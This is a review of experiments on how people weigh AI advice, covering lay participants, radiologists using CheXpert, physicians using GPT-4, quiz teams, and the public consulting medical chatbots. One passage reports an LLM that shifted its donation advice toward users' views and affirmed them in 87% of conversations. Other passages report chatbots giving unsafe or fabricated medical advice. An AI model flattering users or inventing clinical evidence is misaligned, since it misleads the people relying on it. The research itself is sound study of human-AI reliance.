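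### Advice from language models

The statistical models in these experiments gave only a number. An LLM gives reasons in fluent prose and can answer follow-up questions, so people might use its advice differently.

Confidence in one's first answer still seems to make people less likely to use correct AI advice. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people whose initial confidence was above the median gained less from seeing an LLM's answer. Their accuracy improved by 6.4 percentage points less than that of less confident people, and by 9.1 points less when the LLM also stated its confidence. Some of this gap may be harmless, because people who are sure of an answer are often right and have less to gain. The low weight that Kong and colleagues' online workers gave to language models is harder to explain away.

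People can trust an LLM highly without its advice changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. They rated the LLM as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

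The conversations suggest a reason. When the LLM proposed an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers proposed. When asked the same question in isolation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated the user's point of view. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with people will seem trustworthy and give them little reason to change their minds. However, there is no correct amount to donate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have missed a correction.

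People may adopt AI advice almost unchanged when the task is to produce something rather than revise a number. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans people submitted after seeing AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of plans written without advice. Seeing the advice also raised people's confidence in themselves.

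Feedback helps people work out how far to rely on an LLM. Across three experiments with multi-turn conversations, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people could adjust to an assistant's reliability only if they learned the correct answers afterwards. Although feedback led people to abandon a good model in the 2015 betting experiments, without it they have little basis for telling a good adviser from a bad one.

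People still discount AI advice when they have their own answer and feel sure of it, but they do so much less when they don't have one.

### Questions chosen because the AI fails them

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who mostly had no answer of their own. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, and used an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

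The first experiment let people query the LLM live, but about 10% of requests failed, so the later ones used recorded answers. The last three also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, while answering "I don't know" did not change their pay. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

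| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, with payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The share of correct answers fell with AI advice in all five comparisons, and the widely reported fall from 44% to 3% was the largest. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those with AI advice answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 with advice and 29.6 without. Some people must have given up answers they would have got right, because the groups with advice answered more questions but got fewer correct.

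Payment reduced the harm from AI advice a little. In the third experiment, people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. But the paid group with access to AI still answered only 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly. They lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the paid group without AI.

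The experiments used questions the AI gets wrong so that a drop in "I don't know" answers couldn't be explained by people learning from good advice. The results show over-reliance, because just seeing an answer can make people stop admitting ignorance, and they often failed to notice that the answer was wrong.

The same choice means that the results cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether access to it makes them less accurate overall. Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the accuracy of AI assistants. When they put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. The researchers also have not tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that would often be an improvement.

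It is also unclear how unreasonable the participants were. The researchers argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded one half. Paid participants with access to AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that figure is read as a probability, they were right to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI.

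Other researchers have found similar deference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people in experiments at Wharton accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

### When advice looks lopsided

People also judge an AI by the pattern of its answers. Von Felten and colleagues tested this together with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Base-rate neglect would lead the doctor in the earlier example to read the AI's flag the same way whether the chance of disease beforehand was 20% or 5%.

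In the experiment, 46 people decided from vague symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers told them that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. Each person worked with two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected 60 cases for each system so that both were right exactly half the time.

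With the balanced system, people accepted 55% of the AI's corrections (their RAIR) and kept 58% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong (their RSR). With the dengue-heavy system, the figures were 12% and 75%. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the skew and stopped relying on the system, even though it was as accurate as the balanced one.

The participants may have been less mistaken than that reading suggests. The cases came from simulated data with equal numbers of each disease, and the dengue-heavy set had a higher share of dengue. Someone who believed that dengue was very rare had good reason to reject that diagnosis for a patient with vague symptoms, even when the researchers scored it as correct. The very low RAIR could partly reflect people who took the base rate into account.

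The lopsided advice still influenced people. As they worked through its cases, they became more likely to suggest dengue even before they saw the AI's answer. With the balanced system, first guesses of dengue became less common. A person's first answer therefore doesn't always show what they would think without AI, at least after they have used a system for a while.

### When an adviser shares the user's reasons

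Advice can also match a person's reasoning but reach a different conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' responses to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it with those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. For example, it might advise someone who puts friendship above achievement to skip a friend's party and prepare for work, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

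People most often said they would consult the adviser that shared their reasons but not their conclusion (40% of choices), compared with 31% for the adviser that shared both and 29% for the one that shared only their conclusion. So disagreement does not necessarily put people off an adviser, and people might be more receptive to a correction that starts from what they already care about.

The experiment did not test that last step, because Park and colleagues recorded which adviser people would ask, not whether anyone changed their mind. They also inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that was supposed to oppose their view. The preference also faded when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. Participants declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when the task was to give advice and 38% when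 it was to act on their behalf.

### What short, low-stakes tasks cannot establish

Nearly all these experiments last less than an hour and involve small sums. Much larger stakes could change the results considerably, because even payments of 10 cents changed how often people asked for advice about films. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people checked the AI's answers elsewhere, as many would before an expensive decision.

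Short tasks also reveal little about how people come to rely on an adviser over time. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* notes that most evidence on algorithm aversion and appreciation comes from one-off decisions. In the first of its five studies, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Someone who learns this way could come to favour an adviser that is usually slightly better but occasionally far worse.

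Researchers also decide how often the AI errs, and often choose a rate that suits the measurement. The disease experiment needed plenty of wrong advice to measure self-reliance, so its AI was wrong half the time. The film experiments needed an AI that was almost always wrong. How often people followed this advice is a poor guide to how often they would follow advice from a system that is right 95% of the time, because its errors are rare and people have few chances to learn to recognize them.

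The tasks also do not reproduce responsibility for the outcome. The national security professionals who discounted the algorithm made four estimates for entries in an iPad raffle. In an official assessment, they might study the advice more carefully or stick with their own judgment because it would be easier to defend.

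## Experiments with radiologists, physicians and other experts

Doctors and other professionals know their work far better than most laboratory participants know their tasks. This expertise should help them spot an AI's mistakes, but it also gives them firm opinions, and people with firm opinions tend to discount advice. The most detailed study of how professionals combine AI advice with their own judgment used chest X-rays.

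### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights, 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own, from an experiment they first reported in 2023, in a paper last revised in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to diagnose past cases from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. Everyone saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologist also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither.

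The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding but did not explain it. The radiologists gave their own probabilities with a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: opaque areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged correctness against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, who assessed every patient using both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

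A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it, but readings of different X-rays are hard to compare. The researchers therefore ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists read X-rays of different patients under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Only the second and third versions show how the same radiologist's view of the same patient changed, so the researchers estimated the two weights from the readings of those 68 radiologists.

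The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists it advised, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions shifted their own probabilities towards them, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%. Yet their average accuracy did not measurably improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

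### Gains and losses that cancelled out

Average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when they would have confidently ruled out the finding without it.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the losses to double counting: radiologists counted the same evidence twice because they and the AI were looking at the same image. They sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who ignored this overlap but otherwise gave the AI full weight. The table shows how the radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI's prediction. Error is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is counted as 0% or 100%. The average error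 was 22 percentage points.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error (points) | Change for an ideal user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed changes in error, weighted by their shares, add up to a rise of about 0.2 points, which is effectively zero. An ideal user's error would have fallen by almost 8 points, or about a third. The predictions therefore contained a lot of useful information, but the radiologists got almost no benefit from it.

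The mistake is clearest when the AI put the chance of a finding between 20% and 60%. In these cases radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal user would have lowered them. For a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious patch, an AI output of 40% can be evidence against disease, as in the earlier example of the dense shadow. Taken on its own, the same output looks like evidence of disease, because radiologists' estimates averaged only 23% overall.

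The statistical tests support this account. A model in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted their answers far better than models in which they allow for it. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the losses by itself. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent, but still counted some of it twice.

Double counting explains the results better than fear of missing a disease does. Radiologists who worry about being sued might accept the AI's warnings and ignore its reassurance, but these radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. A rule of always reporting the higher of the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities also fitted the data less well.

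### Why distrust is a poor explanation

In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists considered the AI inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before the experiment. Before starting, they all read how CheXpert compared with radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 example patients with its output, and passed a comprehension test.

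Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. The researchers offered some randomly chosen radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities, about as much as the fee for a dozen patients. The AI's effect on these radiologists was not significantly different from its effect on the others. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

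Radiologists can believe that an AI is accurate in general and still misjudge its advice in individual cases. A radiologist may know that the AI outperforms most colleagues but not know how much a prediction of 40% should change their own estimate, or how much of that 40% comes from a shadow they have already considered. Raising this radiologist's trust in the AI would do little to help. If it led them to give the AI more weight without teaching them about the overlap, it could even worsen the errors they make by counting the same evidence twice.

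### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining AI predictions with their own judgment, a hospital could stop asking them to combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction should check it for an opaque area in the lungs. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per case. From the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, they estimated that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding.

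The best choice depends on how much a missed finding costs. If it costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray alone, because the radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely the best option, because the AI does better alone when it is confident, and its predictions make radiologists worse when it is uncertain. Dividing cases to minimise costly errors would also save about half of the radiologists' time.

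This recommendation depends on how the radiologists behaved. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who uses the AI's advice. Even then, 21% of cases should go to the AI alone when a missed finding costs $10,000, because the radiologist would reach the same decision. The analysis also treats one finding at a time, although an X-ray may show several. And radiologists who know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI may start to read them differently.

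The experiment has other limits. CheXpert is seven years old and used only the image, so a current system might leave the radiologist with less to add. Giving a more accurate AI's evidence a quarter weight would also sacrifice more accuracy. The panel's consensus could be wrong, and a radiologist who correctly disagreed with it was scored as wrong, although the main results held when the researchers used other standards or kept only the clear cases. Radiologists might also learn to use a familiar system better over months of practice with feedback, but the training was too brief to test this.

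### Which radiologists gained

The AI improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance could give the AI only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would benefit. They studied 140 participants in the experiment, this time using 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited.

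Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much AI helped them either. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship when they measured skill and improvement on the same cases. When they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, they could no longer distinguish the relationship from chance. A radiologist who does unusually badly on a set of cases has probably had some bad luck, and will tend to do better on the next reading with or without help. If researchers use the same cases for both measurements, this recovery looks like a benefit of the AI.

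The AI's own accuracy mattered more. Seeing its probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the panel's average, but increased their error by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The AI was that far off in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in which it was within 20 points.

Automation neglect offers only partial protection against bad advice. Even people who give an AI little weight can be badly misled by a confident error, because it counts as very strong evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a finding, a radiologist correctly puts this patient's chance at 5%, and the AI wrongly reports 90%. If radiologists give a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own assessment, the radiologist's estimate rises to 19%.

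How well people know their own accuracy may affect how much AI helps them. A later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), used data from all 227 radiologists to compare each one's average confidence with how often they were right. Accuracy averaged 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, and these figures are high partly because many of the 15 findings are rare. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, as much as the average gain. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more.

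Considering both traits together also helps explain why skill alone predicts so little. Less accurate radiologists make more errors that the AI can correct. But Martin's estimates change when Martin adds confidence to the analysis, which implies that these radiologists also tend to misjudge their own accuracy more, offsetting part of that advantage.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Neither trait was a statistically significant predictor in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the result for confidence weakened under some other reasonable measures. The analysis also does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

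### Physicians and chatbots

CheXpert gave its users a probability directly, but a doctor who consults a chatbot has to write a question and then find the important parts of the reply. These extra steps give the doctor more ways to miss a correct answer.

Two randomised trials led by the physician Ethan Goh tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which newer models have long since overtaken. In the first, published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, the GPT-4 group's median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, not significantly better than the other group's. The oncologist Roupen Odabashian, in *The Doctors Were Fine. The AI Was Excellent*, gives the other group's score as 74% and says GPT-4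 alone scored about 16 points higher than that.

The physicians therefore gained at most a small part of what the model could have offered them. Odabashian attributes this to doctors anchoring on their first impression and using the tool to confirm it. That explanation fits the laboratory evidence on people who already have an answer, but it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the doctors did this, wrote poor questions or overlooked useful advice.

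The second trial, published in 2025, tested 92 physicians on treatment and other management decisions, revealing each case in stages, as in real practice. This time, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Bokov and colleagues report the same pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians used an AI system designed for collaboration.

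The two Goh trials may have had different results because their tasks differed. A diagnosis often has one right answer, so a doctor who already favours another must give it up to benefit from the AI. An open-ended plan has many parts, so a doctor can add a test or precaution the AI suggests without admitting a mistake.

### When doctors accept most corrections

Specialists sometimes accept most of an accurate AI's corrections. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answers. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of those readings and were right in 379 of the 395. The doctors therefore accepted at least 84% of the AI's corrections, even assuming that the AI was right every time a doctor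 rejected its advice and ended up wrong. The comparable figure (the RAIR) in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed was 34%.

The doctors had good reason to defer to this AI, because it was right in at least three quarters of the disagreements. After seeing its advice, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's diagnosis had matched the doctor's correct first answer, so wrong diagnoses from the AI cannot explain most of these changes.

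Professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, no more often than senior residents, who were right in 14 of 30. The overall totals imply that junior residents were right in only 8 of 48. The numbers are small, but some experience seems to help doctors choose when to override an AI. The professors' further experience seems to have made them more reluctant to follow the AI without improving that choice.

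### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments deliberately gave doctors bad advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate suggestions for all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six.

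In one case, the patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the information the physicians had received. A physician could have caught this error by comparing the suggestion with the case notes. The course did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors, but because everyone took it, the trial does not show whether it helped.

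Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger American study from 2023, which Bihorac also describes. When they showed 457 clinicians systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level.

Intensive care doctors coped better with poor advice in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly less good in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose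 the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. This comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better with no advice.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, but laypeople's accuracy fell.

Doctors seem better able to resist bad advice when they can recognise the error from their own knowledge. Critical care physicians routinely choose treatments for sepsis, so they can judge a recommendation themselves. The clinicians in the 2023 study saw consistently biased predictions, and that kind of bias is hard to notice in any single case. But the experiments also differed in their doctors, tasks and types of error, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

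### The AI label and the evidence of outcomes

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. It tested whether the same advice influences doctors more when they believe it comes from a person, as it should if they dislike AI itself. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human.

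This is further evidence that distrust of machines is not the main cause of under-reliance among doctors. But it does not show that they used the advice well. People also give too little weight to advice from other people, so doctors who treat the two sources equally could be neglecting both.

Doctors can also keep trusting an AI when the evidence contradicts it. DHInsights (2026) describes a July 2026 study of two experiments in which physicians trusted an AI's classifications of patients over their own evidence, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect. Radiologists who discounted CheXpert had their own opinions to defend, whereas these physicians had outcome data, which they apparently interpreted through the AI's categories. Feedback may therefore correct excessive reliance only if people judge the AI by the results without relying on its categories to interpret them.

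### Expert quiz players who chose when to use an AI

Experts can use AI advice very well under the right conditions. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. Outside developers had built the systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players knew nothing about the systems at first and learned their strengths by watching them play.

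On some questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own as soon as it was ready. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost it points, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and lost points that its AI teammates would have won. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they usually muted later than they should have.

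On the other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AI teammates with reasons and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. This procedure measures reliance directly, and the results were unusually good:

| Source of the answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
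| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams showed clear complementarity, doing better than both the players alone and even a perfect choice between the two AI systems. They missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

One reason is that in 50.7% of cases the players had no first answer or were not confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The questions also suited collaboration, because their writers designed them so that people and AI systems would struggle with different things. A quiz answer may also be easier to check than a diagnosis. A player who could not recall a name may recognise that it fits the clues, whereas a radiologist who sees "40%" has no similar way to check it.

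The players found it much harder to use a correct answer from one AI teammate when the other teammate agreed with their own wrong answer. In that situation, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be sound reasoning. The player and one teammate favoured the wrong answer and only the other teammate favoured the right one, so even an ideal user would sometimes have failed to switch.

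When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance. The players relied mostly on their own knowledge of the subject and on whether the two AI systems agreed. They also favoured explanations that quoted the question or used similar wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct.

With practice, the teams got better at choosing between their two AI teammates when these disagreed, and the rate at which they picked the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Unlike the radiologists, they could compare several systems and see how each performed as they played. But there were only nine teams, and they competed for small prizes in a game they enjoyed, where mistakes lost them points but harmed nobody.

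## Experiments with the public and medical chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have a harder task than the radiologists or quiz players did. They have to decide which symptoms to mention, and they usually lack the medical knowledge to judge the reply.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine falling ill at home. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They said which healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

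Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers counted a response as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (an LLM that also searches the internet), or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

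| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: LLM alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right service: LLM alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right service: person's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

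The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did. Their odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of service. Overall, people chose the right one 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

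The LLMs were much better at naming conditions than at choosing a service. Someone who copied every recommendation about where to seek care would have been wrong in 44% of cases on average, so users had less to gain from following that advice. In a public summary of the study, Bean and colleagues say people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming the condition but not for deciding where to get help, which matters more for a patient's safety.

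### Where the correct answers were lost

On average, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone. When people used them, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the LLMs working alone and the conversations, and by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the final answers.

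Part of the early loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of LLM and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although these details might have pointed to gallstones.

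The chatbots made mistakes too. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most serious example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, which may explain the difference that Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency. But GPT-4o should have recommended emergency care to the first person too, because the same symptoms can mean meningitis, another emergency on the doctors' list.

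Two papers from Google, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to people's difficulty in giving the chatbot the facts it needed. The figures for each stage do not support this, because more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

People then had to pick the right condition from several. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so people could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

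Participants could score well without telling right conditions from wrong ones, because the question asked for all relevant conditions and wrong ones carried no penalty. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been marked correct about 69% of the time. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect people who wrote down only one condition.

Disbelief is unlikely to be the main explanation. After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, although they had done worse at naming conditions. One user justified a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who worked on the study says participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they wrote their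 final answer. Others may have considered the right condition and dismissed it, which would look the same in the data.

An LLM's mention of a relevant condition may do little to help users identify it. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than either of the other two LLMs, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between LLMs were small enough that this could be partly chance.

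### Why exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict the result

Developers often test medical LLMs on questions from doctors' licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each LLM's score with how well people did when they used it. The two results were largely unrelated. In several cases an LLM scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

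An exam question already gives the relevant facts in medical language, and usually little else, so whoever wrote it has done the work that the Oxford participants found difficult. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first description and a well-formulated case the "preformulation gap". The LLM also answers the exam question itself, so the test cannot show whether a person would overlook a correct answer.

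Simulated patients are meant to be a cheaper way to test medical chatbots than recruiting real people. One LLM plays the patient and discusses its symptoms with another LLM. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right service 57.3% of the time.

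The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choice of service, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right service or all chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied. Ten copies of one LLM with the same instructions are closer to one patient asked ten times than to ten patients. A developer who relied on simulated patients would underestimate the losses and would not know which scenarios to check for them.

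### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and newer LLMs have since surpassed the three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would also do better.

More medical knowledge alone cannot help users much, because the LLMs in the Oxford study could already answer correctly on their own in nearly every case. If users ended up with the same proportion of the LLM's correct answers, an LLM that was always right would raise their score from 34.5% to only about 36%. To raise it much further, a newer model would have to draw out more information from users or present its answer better.

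Advice on where to seek care has more room for improvement, and recent models do well at it when no patient is involved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on urgency in 88.7% of its responses and underestimated the urgency in 4.7%. The corresponding figures were 82.0% and 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 75.3% and 13.3% for Grok 4.1.

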